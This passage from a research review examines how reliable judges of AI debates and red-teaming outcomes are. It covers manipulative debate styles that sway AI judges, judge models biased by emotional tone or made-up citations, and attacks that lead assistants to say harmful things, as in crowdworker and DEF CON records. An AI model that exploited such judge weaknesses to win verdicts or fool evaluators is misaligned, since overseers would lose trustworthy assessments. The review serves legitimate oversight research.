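Liu and colleagues told the models to use these styles, so the experiment doesn't show that models would learn them on their own. They also kept a rewritten debate only if it had moved the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so ordinary jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect. However, a debater trained on thousands of verdicts would also keep whatever persuaded the judge.

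About half of all verdicts were right, which is about what guessing would achieve. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time, so high confidence did not indicate a correct verdict. There were only about a hundred of these judges, however, which is too few to establish that they were less accurate than the less confident ones.

More confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side. The 30% of judges who later identified the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate about the culprit. Recognizing the manipulation might have made them less likely to choose that side. However, they answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased.

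Judges also did better when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. However, the order was the same in every version of each story, so the true accusation always came first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories in which it came second may have been harder, which could also explain the difference.

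### Whether confident judges are right

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), also from October 2026, reported a more hopeful result. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and recruited participants so that about half began with a false belief about their subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question, for example whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported research.

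Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Among judges who had a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more errors to correct. The final gap of about 9 points could be due to chance, since the percentages imply only 80 to 90 judges in each group. The improvement within the debate group is therefore better established than debate's advantage over consultancy.

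More confident judges were right more often. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read debates and found that 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 and 75% of those who gave at least 85. The last group was still overconfident by at least 10 points.

The table compares the most confident human judges after debates in four experiments.

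| Experiment | All verdicts that were right | Confidence of the selected judges | Selected verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 75% or more | 94% |
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 95% or more | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | 61% | 85 or more out of 100 | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues | 52% | 6 or 7 out of 7 | Less than 50% |

Judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right where they were more accurate overall. Rahman and colleagues' judges fit this pattern, as they were right in 70% of their verdicts and clearly overconfident. If people express similar confidence on easy and hard questions, they will look cautious on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones. Debate may therefore improve calibration partly by making the question easier, without making judges better at assessing their own uncertainty.

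Training may also have contributed. Khan and colleagues selected their 21 judges from 30 candidates and gave them weeks of practice, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges had one practice round. The experiments also used different subjects and debaters, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

Combining the verdicts of several judges can help if the more confident judges are more often right. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts in small groups, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

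### Models as judges of a debate

Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges, most of them older or smaller than the debaters. The results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
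| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were too large to be plausibly due to chance. Most of the models already knew the answers, so a debate could correct few of their answers but mislead them on many. The human judges, by contrast, had started below 50%. Stronger models have come out since, so these results may not hold for current ones.

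In another version, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or false general belief about the subject. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the debate strengthened whichever belief it had been given. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those given the false one. The judges weren't assigned a side in the debate, but the belief they were given was close to one. Their instructions told them to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, but also to answer from the assigned perspective, so some of them may have been role-playing.

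When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate and had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Copies with the right answer switched to the majority's answer somewhat more often than copies with the wrong one, although they had been more confident. A panel of neutral judges can therefore share an error or persuade one another of it.

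An experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) helps explain why debates assist some model judges and not others. A model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a critic first said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Unlike the fault-finding reviewers in the previous section, this critic could conclude that the solution was right.

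The researchers tested five pairs of models and scored the judges with macro-F1. This measure gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. With a critic, the score rose by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and did not change detectably in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions without rejecting many more of the correct ones.

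In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims itself. Neither was true in the other two pairs. For example, when gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, 67% to 82% of its responses included its own check, depending on the format. With a critic, this fell to 16% to 31%, because the judge mostly summarized what the two sides had said.

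Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability. They measured yes/no verdicts, so a judge that approved fewer bad solutions was not necessarily better calibrated.

### Calibrated judges that irrelevant details can sway

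Typed decision models, a recent kind of model, read a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models and seven ordinary language models on choosing the better of two answers. The test did not involve a debate, but debate judges also have to choose between two competing texts.

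The researchers measured calibration on the original answers, then changed something that should not affect the verdict. They swapped the answers, added a made-up citation, claimed that most people preferred one answer, or rewrote an answer in an emotional tone. They counted a bias only when a judge reacted wrongly in clearly more than 5% of cases, beyond the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt twice.

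Each of the eight decision models was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. On a varied set of user questions, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, and the better calibrated models were not less biased. Solar Decide had the worst ECE, with an average confidence of 90% but only 67% of its verdicts right, yet it had the fewest confirmed biases. That count is partly misleading, because the model's answers to repeated prompts varied so much that seven of its tests were inconclusive.

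Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made these answers less clear, which would be a legitimate reason to mark them down. A made-up citation made the judge less likely to choose the answer that contained it. Accuracy fell from 66% to 41% when the citation was in the better answer, and rose to 81% when it was in the worse one. The judge was reacting to the citation in both cases, so the rise doesn't mean that it had become more discerning.

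A judge can be both calibrated and biased because a calibration result describes only the cases tested. Suppose a judge gives 80% to each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are right. If someone then rewrites the right answers in a tone that the judge dislikes, its estimates for them might fall to 40%, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the original answers. In a debate, a losing debater has a reason to look for whatever sways the judge, so such changes would not occur at random.

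Models are less likely to reverse a confident verdict in response to some of these changes. In ten of the twelve tests, the decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Citations in the better answer and emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts.

Bias from the order of the answers is now easy to avoid. The two language models from 2024 changed 21% and 37% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, beyond their ordinary variation, while the five from 2026 changed at most 6%. All eight decision models still had this bias, but averaging the probabilities from both orders cancels it. Tone and citations are harder to correct for, and they also affected the newest language models.

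A neutral role removes the judge's own reason to favor one side, but its earlier beliefs and the advocates' style can still sway it, and it still lacks any evidence that both advocates left out. Testers who want to rely on a judge's probabilities, including its estimate of whether an attack will work, would need to check how accurate they are when the advocates are trying to win. None of these experiments had the advocates estimate the same probability as the judge, so it remains unclear whether having no side makes a judge better calibrated than an advocate with the same evidence.

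## Experiments with people assigned to a side

Spamann compared the predictions of law students who played advocates and judges in the same case. The students worked in groups of three, in which two argued opposite sides of a case before the US Supreme Court and the third sat as a justice. Afterwards, everyone predicted the winner. The advocates leaned toward the side they had been randomly assigned, and the justices' predictions fell in between.

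### Two advocates and a judge

The case, *United States v. Newman*, concerned fund managers who had traded on inside information that reached them through a chain of people. An appeals court had overturned their convictions. In the mock hearing, the US government was the petitioner (the side asking the Supreme Court to reverse that decision), and Newman was the respondent.

The 391 students took part over six semesters at two law schools. In five semesters, they learned their roles in class, spent 15 to 30 minutes reading the same short account of the case, and argued it for ten minutes. In the other semester, they received their roles and a longer text five days ahead and argued for 24 minutes. Afterward, in an anonymous survey, the students predicted who would win at the Supreme Court and rated their certainty from 50% to 100%.

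| Role | Share predicting that the petitioner would win | Approximate mean probability of a petitioner win |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioner's counsel | 50% | 50% |
| Justice | 40% | 46% |
| Respondent's counsel | 20% | 37% |

The gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups of advocates has a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 41 points. It appeared in every semester.

The last column is an estimate, which assumes that the students' average certainty of about 71% was the same in every role and for both predictions. If so, the advocates' probabilities differed by only about 13 points. Many students must have been close to undecided, so a modest change in probability was enough to reverse their prediction. On the complement test, the petitioner's counsel gave their own side about 50% and the respondent's counsel gave theirs about 63%, for a total of about 113%.

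The justices' 40% was 5 points above the midpoint between the two advocates (35%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The justices clearly differed from the respondent's counsel, but with about 130 students in each role, their 10-point difference from the petitioner's counsel could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether being assigned a side affected both advocates equally.

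The experiment doesn't show whose forecasts were right, because the Supreme Court declined to hear the real case and there is no outcome to compare them with. Spamann also points out that a 30-point gap doesn't mean every advocate was biased. The gap would be the same if the role determined the predictions of three students in ten and had no effect on the other seven.

Differences in information probably explain little of the gap, since the students in each group had heard the same argument and most had read the same text. But they made their forecasts only after arguing, so some of the bias may have come from preparing and presenting a case, not from the assignment alone.

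### How quickly the bias appeared

Most of the students had been in their roles for 40 minutes or less when they made their predictions. The gap was about the same, at 29 points, among those who had known their role for five days. However, the extra time was not randomly assigned, and the five-day group included only 51 advocates, so this comparison could have missed a moderate effect of time.

Earlier research had found the bias after much longer preparation. Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin surveyed law students at the end of moot court competitions, in which students argue practice appeals. According to Spamann, the students had spent a median of more than 30 hours on the case, and at three of the four schools sides were assigned effectively at random. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions in civil lawsuits, reports that the students judged both the evidence and the moral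 value of the arguments to strongly favor their own side.

In two of Spamann's semesters, half the students saw a reminder before making their predictions that they had been advocates but should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer." The gap between the advocates was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points among the other students who had learned their roles in class. The reminder had no detectable effect, but only 51 advocates saw it, and the confidence interval for their gap runs from about zero to 52 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect.

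As evidence that the bias can outlast the role, Spamann cites an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner. They asked people without legal training to act as interns for either the prosecutor or the defense and sketch the pleadings in a criminal case.

### Litigants who fail to settle

This research began in 1993, when George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues started a series of bargaining experiments based on one lawsuit. One participant played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another played the driver of the car. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted the award made by a real judge who had read the same material. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

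*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) summarizes a 1993 experiment in which the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants'.

This kind of disagreement can prevent a settlement that would leave both sides better off. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. Suppose each side has only one more fee to pay if they don't settle. A plaintiff who expects the judge to award $50,000 should accept anything above $45,000, and a defendant who expects an award of $30,000 should pay anything below $35,000, so no amount satisfies both. They can agree only if the plaintiff expects at most $10,000 more than the defendant does.

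*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment in which the average gap was $6,562 among the 39 pairs who settled and $41,800 among the 10 who did not.

This correlation does not prove that the bias prevented settlement, because a stubborn person might both make extreme predictions and refuse reasonable offers. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes by Autor (2006), describes a 1995 experiment that tested whether the bias was the cause by varying when people learned their role. Some participants knew their role before they read the evidence. Others read the evidence and made their predictions first, then learned their role just before negotiating.

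Learning their role before predicting widened the gap between the two sides' predictions by $25,491. Participants who predicted without a role unsurprisingly showed no such bias, since they had no side to favor. More importantly, they also settled more often, even though by then they had a side and the same financial reasons to bargain hard, which suggests that the impression they formed while neutral lasted.

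Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and found smaller effects in the same direction. The effect on predictions of the judge's award fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39. Pairs who knew their roles first still settled less often, but a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis that the timing had no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless count the replication as a success. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favor accounted for the whole effect on settlement.

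### Debaters who persuade themselves

The law students and litigants were mostly novices, and their cases were exercises. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 experienced debaters at four international competitions in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The organizers randomly assigned them to argue for or against motions on subjects such as freedom of movement in the European Union. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic.

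The researchers asked debaters to estimate the probability of a factual statement that would help one side's case if it were true. They also asked for the probability that the proposition would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, and called this the debater's confidence. They excluded the debater's own room so that the answer would reflect the strength of the case and not the debater's opinion of their own skill.

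Before the debaters knew their motions and sides, future proposers and opponents held the same factual beliefs on average. The two groups' average beliefs diverged during the 15 minutes of preparation, before anyone had given a speech.

| Estimate | Gap after preparation | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements that favor the proposition | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Success of the proposition in other rooms | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |

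The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the two online competitions. After an hour of hearing both sides, neither gap had changed by more than chance could explain. The debaters had learned something, though, as the average debater there could think of 2.8 arguments for the opposing side before the debate and 3.5 afterwards.

Preparation seems to cause some of the bias, which is consistent with one-sided search. Debaters thought of more arguments for their own side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this partly explained the change in their beliefs.

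More experienced debaters had a smaller gap in their factual beliefs but not in their forecasts. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of debating, compared with 10 points among the others. The gap in confidence was about 6 points in both groups.

The researchers also asked the online competitions' adjudicators about the same facts. The adjudicators knew the motions but had no side. On average, they gave statements favoring the proposition a 54.6% chance of being true, between the two sides' averages of 51.5% and 60.5%. They are a less reliable control group than Spamann's justices because they were experts in judging debates and were not randomly assigned to that role.

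### Whether the debaters believed their answers

An advocate could report a biased estimate without believing it, out of loyalty to the team or a wish to sound confident. Schwardmann and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a proper scoring rule based on the Brier score, which gave participants a better chance of winning a prize if their answers were more accurate.

At the online competitions, the prize was €5 for some answers and €50 for others. If debaters had been knowingly giving biased answers, the larger prize should have reduced the gap. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 points with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, but the data are compatible both with the larger prize having no effect and with an effect large enough to remove the gap. The evidence that debaters believed their own answers is therefore stronger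 for the factual questions than for the questions about confidence.

Other results also suggest that the factual beliefs were sincere. On the second day of each online competition, the debaters answered questions about the facts behind all five motions. The gap was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates, even though they had since argued at least one unrelated motion. They had also answered the same questions before the competition, so a wish to be consistent would have made the gap smaller.

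Adjudicators also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side. This fits Trivers's theory of self-deception, though it would also occur if debaters knew more good arguments for positions they already held.

The bias lowered the debaters' chance of winning the prize money, which averaged about 65%, compared with 69% for the adjudicators. Someone who always answered 50% would have had a 75% chance under this scoring rule. Even the adjudicators did worse than that, so the bias from having a side was only part of the debaters' error.

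### Experts who are supposed to be neutral

Unlike advocates, expert witnesses are supposed to be impartial no matter who pays them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether they are in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders' files and led each one to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defense.

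According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, every expert met a real attorney and then scored the same four offenders. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, though not every expert was biased. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a difference that large would mean that a prosecution expert would give a higher score than a defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

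The bias was stronger on a checklist for psychopathic traits than on a more standardized tool for predicting new offenses. A fixed scoring procedure may therefore reduce bias.

In real cases, experts can also choose whom to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would accept death penalty cases from the defense but not from the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 18 tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. Murrie and colleagues avoided this self-selection by deciding which side each expert appeared to work for.

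Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe an experiment in Germany that added a neutral role and a possible remedy for bias. They recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess the credibility of witnesses. Each read about an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse and estimated the chance that the allegation was credible. The participants believed they were working for the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or, in the neutral role, the court.

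Participants working for the victim's lawyer gave an average estimate of about 27%, those working for the defense about 20% and those working for the court about 28%. These differences could be due to chance. However, the role affected which evidence participants considered most important. All three groups mostly chose evidence against the allegation, but those working for the defense did so more than those working for the victim's lawyer.

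Even this effect may not come from the role alone. The defense and the victim's lawyer each sent a letter stressing their own side's view, while the court's letter presented both views. The three groups therefore started with different information, as real experts often do.

Half the participants used a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which American intelligence analysts developed. They listed the relevant evidence and marked whether each item fitted or contradicted each of three explanations: that the abuse had happened, that the accuser was lying, or that someone had influenced the accuser's account. They then discarded evidence that fitted all three equally well and favored the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method did not reduce the bias. Participants still had to choose the evidence and decide what it meant, and their side could influence both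 decisions.

### Which remedies worked

The table compares four attempts to reduce the gap between the two sides' estimates.

| Remedy | Experiment | Gap without the remedy | Gap with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to be neutral | Spamann | 31 points | 26 points |
| Ten times the prize for accuracy | Schwardmann and colleagues | 7.5 points (facts), 9.0 points (confidence) | 8.1 points (facts), 5.0 points (confidence) |
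| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Otzipka and Volbert | 6 points | 8 points |
| Listing the weaknesses of one's own case | Babcock and colleagues | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Only the last change was too large to plausibly be due to chance. Babcock and colleagues used the motorcycle case again, with 49 pairs of business students. In 23 pairs, both sides had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before making their predictions. Of these pairs, 96% settled, compared with 65% of the others.

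The exercise seems to have removed the bias without making the two sides agree. Judging by the standard errors, the gap between their predictions varied more from pair to pair with the exercise than without it. The two predictions often still differed widely, but the plaintiff's was no longer usually higher. Babcock and colleagues did not report whether the predictions came closer to the judge's actual award.

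The instructions may have caused part of the improvement. Before being asked for weaknesses, participants were told that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect and more than defendants expect. They could have adjusted their predictions accordingly without thinking about any weakness. However, Babcock and colleagues report that simply telling people about the bias had no effect in their earlier research. People expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

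Similar remedies have failed in other experiments. According to Otzipka and Volbert, earlier researchers asked people assessing a witness statement to consider the evidence on both sides, or gave them alternative accounts of what might have happened. Neither removed the bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which people investigated a student accused of cheating, on behalf of either the student or the university. The investigators were biased even though they were told to be fair and objective.

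Another remedy is to break the estimate into parts. In a 2018 experiment that Spamann describes, Mark Schweizer asked people for each probability needed in a Bayesian calculation and then showed them the result. This eliminated the bias. The calculation stops people from choosing an overall answer that doesn't follow from their own assumptions, but it cannot correct those assumptions.

Small biases in several estimates can combine into a large bias in the conclusion. Suppose a neutral person thinks that a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that a piece of evidence would turn up 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. After seeing the evidence, this person should put the chance at 60%. An advocate who shifts the three numbers in the claim's favor, to 55%, 70% and 30%, would get 74%.

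### What to test in models

These experiments suggest what to look for in models, but they cannot show that models have the same bias. Expert witnesses may want more work from the same client, and debaters care about their reputations, but a model has no career to protect. It might still favor its side because it learned from text written by human advocates or because its earlier arguments influence its next answer, but experiments on people cannot test either explanation.

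The size of the effect in people is also a poor guide to its size in AI models, because it varies widely by topic and setting. Debaters' factual beliefs about using private military companies against terrorism shifted more than three times as much as the average for all motions. The average effect in the debating competitions was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies.

The human results are also not directly comparable with those of Prasad and Nguyen, because the tasks and scoring rules differed. The human debaters forecast other people's debates under a rule that rewarded honesty, and they disagreed by only 6 to 8 points. Prasad and Nguyen's debating models bet on their own success under a rule that rewarded large bets, and they disagreed by 50 points even when they were copies of each other.

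Researchers could make the comparison fairer by asking a model, after its debate, how likely its side would be to win if other models argued the same motion. If the model gave its side high odds only in its own debate, it would probably be overrating its own speeches. If it also gave its side high odds in the other debates, it would be overrating the case it had to defend. Asking the same question before the first speech as well would show whether the bias appears during preparation, as it did in people.

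Researchers could also test whether it matters when the role is assigned, but repeating the 1995 experiment exactly might not work. People who read the evidence before learning their role have already formed an impression of it. A model can return to all the evidence after it learns its role, so assigning the role last may not prevent bias. Researchers could have the model write down a probability first, then assign its role and ask again. They would need to hide the first number from some copies of the model, because Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible earlier answer can affect a model's confidence.

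## Red-teaming records: who says the attack worked

If an attacker and a defender estimate different chances of success for the same attacks, only the outcomes can show whose estimates are closer. In red-teaming, the outcome usually depends on the judgment of the attacker, a reviewer or a model, so a test of the estimates can be no more reliable than that judgment.

No published red-teaming record seems to contain attackers' forecasts of whether their attacks would work. The records do contain attackers' ratings of their own success, and verdicts from other people and from models on whether the attacks worked. These ratings and verdicts show how reliable the outcomes would be if someone did collect forecasts.

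### Attackers who rated their own success

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers. In each attack, a worker tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful, usually over one to four exchanges, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

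The models are long obsolete, so the 35% is a poor guide to current systems. It also depended on how the researchers ran the task. They let the workers decide what counted as harmful. At every step, they showed the workers two responses and asked for the more harmful one, which gave each attack twice as many chances. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some attacks also needed expert knowledge to evaluate, and a worker without it could have mistaken a made-up answer for a success.

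The record is still useful because other people rated some of the same transcripts. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 attacks on the same scale as the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Raters | Ratings compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
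| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

Kappa for a group is roughly the average over all pairs of raters. One attacker and three reviewers form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If the reviewers' kappa was 0.55 and the whole group's was 0.49, the average kappa between the attacker and a reviewer must have been about 0.43. If each rater called 35% of attacks successful, two reviewers would agree on about 80% of the attacks, and the attacker and a reviewer on about 74%.

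This extra disagreement does not show that attackers exaggerated. Suppose an attacker and a reviewer disagree about 26 of 100 attacks. If each sees success in 13 that the other calls failures, they report the same success rate. If the attacker claims success in all 26, the attacker's rate is 26 points higher. Finding the direction of any bias requires comparing the attackers' average ratings with the reviewers', but Ganguli and colleagues did not report that comparison.

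The attackers also knew what they were trying to achieve, and most came from a different crowdwork platform than the reviewers. Either difference could have lowered agreement without any bias from the attacker's role.

Ganguli and colleagues also used a model to score how harmless each response was. Its scores tended to fall as the attackers' ratings of their success rose, but attacks with the same rating received widely varying scores. The model had been trained on the attackers' own choices of the more harmful response, so it was not an independent check. If the attackers shared a low standard for what counts as harmful, the model would have learned it too. Its scale also had no threshold for success, so the scores could not show whether 35% was too high.

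The two measures differed even on a main result. The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with the size of the target model, but larger versions of one type of assistant were harder to attack according to the harmlessness scores. The researchers had trained that type to get high scores from the same kind of harmlessness model, so the larger versions may partly have become better at getting high scores.

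Before each attack, the workers wrote a short description of their plan. If the researchers had also asked for a probability of success at that point, they would have had tens of thousands of forecasts.

### A contest with outside judges

A 2023 contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, came closer to testing attackers' beliefs about their success. According to *Generative Red Team Challenge*, slides of the initial results, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with AI models. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading because they believed they had completed a challenge, such as getting a model to make a mathematical error. An independent panel judged the submissions, according to the organizers' statement in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

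The panel accepted 2,702 submissions, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which would fit if about 430 submissions were still ungraded.) If participants had been calibrated and had submitted only when they thought success more likely than not, the panel would have accepted at least half.

The shortfall may reflect overconfidence, but it has other possible explanations. Participants were competing for points, so submitting a doubtful conversation made sense if rejections carried no penalty. The panel may have rejected some real successes. Participants would also overrate their submissions to some extent simply because they chose which conversations to submit, as happens when an attacker picks the plan that looks best.

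Acceptance also varied by challenge. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates of 76% for mathematical errors, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal claims. Attackers may judge their own success better when it is easy to check, as with arithmetic, but the panel may also have been stricter about some subjects.

The contest's 2024 successor also tested the judging process. In AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, the organizers invited participants to challenge how an adjudication team handled their reports, and promised to publish every report and appeal. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that judges reviewed each report by hand and that what counts as a failure is subjective.

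### How well model judges recognize success

People cannot review millions of outputs, so testers often use models as judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four such judges with 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five attack methods to make 100 harmful requests to four target models. People rated the outputs from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 3 or higher as harmful.

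On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy also depended on the target model. For one attack method, the same judge correctly classified 45% of one model's outputs and 58% of another's. Changing the threshold for calling an output harmful would not have helped much. On one target model's outputs, one judge could barely rank harmful outputs above harmless ones, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

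These figures come from an unusually hard sample. To save labor, the researchers had people label only outputs that another model judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the clear refusals. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 outputs and is right on all 900 clear refusals but on only 55 of the 100 doubtful cases. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, even though it does little better than chance on the doubtful cases. Including easy cases may partly explain why earlier studies found that such judges agreed well with people.

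The doubtful cases matter most for an attack success rate because they include most of the false successes. In this sample, the first judge flagged 6,642 outputs as successful attacks, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) Nobody labeled the outputs that the judge cleared, so we can't tell from this study how many real successes it missed.

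False successes accumulate when an attacker makes many attempts. Testers usually count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one in a set of 100. In one comparison, an attack method that tried each request up to 10,000 times had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes. An attacker forecasting this judge's verdicts would score well by predicting the judge's mistakes.

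Some model judges do much better. Olmo, Zhang and Tracy reported in *Simulated Control Evaluations* (October 2026) that a model judge separated successful from failed attacks well (AUROC 0.98) but overestimated the attacks' success rate by 3.7 percentage points.

### When a model judges its own responses

A judge may also be the same model as the target. Since models tend to rate their own actions as less risky, such a judge might miss attacks that worked on it. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) includes a test that could detect this. A specially trained attacker pursued five harmful goals against each of three models, and a panel of three judges scored every response from 1 to 5. The attacker never saw the scores, and each judge saw only the goal, the scoring rules and the latest response.

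Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 were both the targets and the judges. Every response was therefore rated by the model that wrote it, and the software flagged those ratings for comparison. There were about 336 ratings in total, too few to show whether the judges favored their own responses.

Four of the 15 conversations (27%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52%) ended in a successful attack. An attack counted as successful only if at least two judges gave it a 4 or 5. All three judges did so for each of the four successes, so leaving out the model that was judging itself would not have changed any of them. However, Owiredu-Ashley did not report human labels for the same responses, so all three judges could have been wrong.

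The attacker model also refused to attack in three rounds, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks than the other two, which may have made it look more resistant. Forecasters predicting attack success need to specify whether the attacker's refusal counts as a failed attack.

### How a noisy judge distorts a good forecast

Suppose 10% of attacks succeed. The judge flags 90% of the real successes, but also 30% of the failures. In 1,000 attacks, the results would be:

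| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Attack failed | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The reported success rate is 36%, but only 90 of the 360 reported successes are real. The judge labels most successful attacks and most failed attacks correctly, but failures are nine times as common, so the 270 failures it mislabels as successes outnumber the 90 successes it correctly identifies.

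If 10% of attacks succeed but 36% are reported as successes, an attacker who gives every attack a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but looks underconfident by 26 percentage points when judged by the reports. An attacker who gives every attack a 36% chance looks perfectly calibrated by the same reports, despite being overconfident by 26 points.

| Attacker's estimate | Brier score, real outcomes | Brier score, judge's verdicts |
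|---|---|---|
| 10% for every attack | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 36% for every attack | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Relying on the judge's verdicts also distorts the measure of how well an attacker ranks attacks by their chance of success. An attacker who knew in advance exactly which attacks would succeed would have a true AUROC of 1, but would score only 0.62 against the judge's verdicts. Anyone who trusted those verdicts would conclude that the attacker had little idea which attacks would work.

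The direction of the error depends on how likely the attacks are to succeed. If a calibrated attacker gives a group of attacks a probability p, the judge will report success in a share of them equal to

0.90p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.60p

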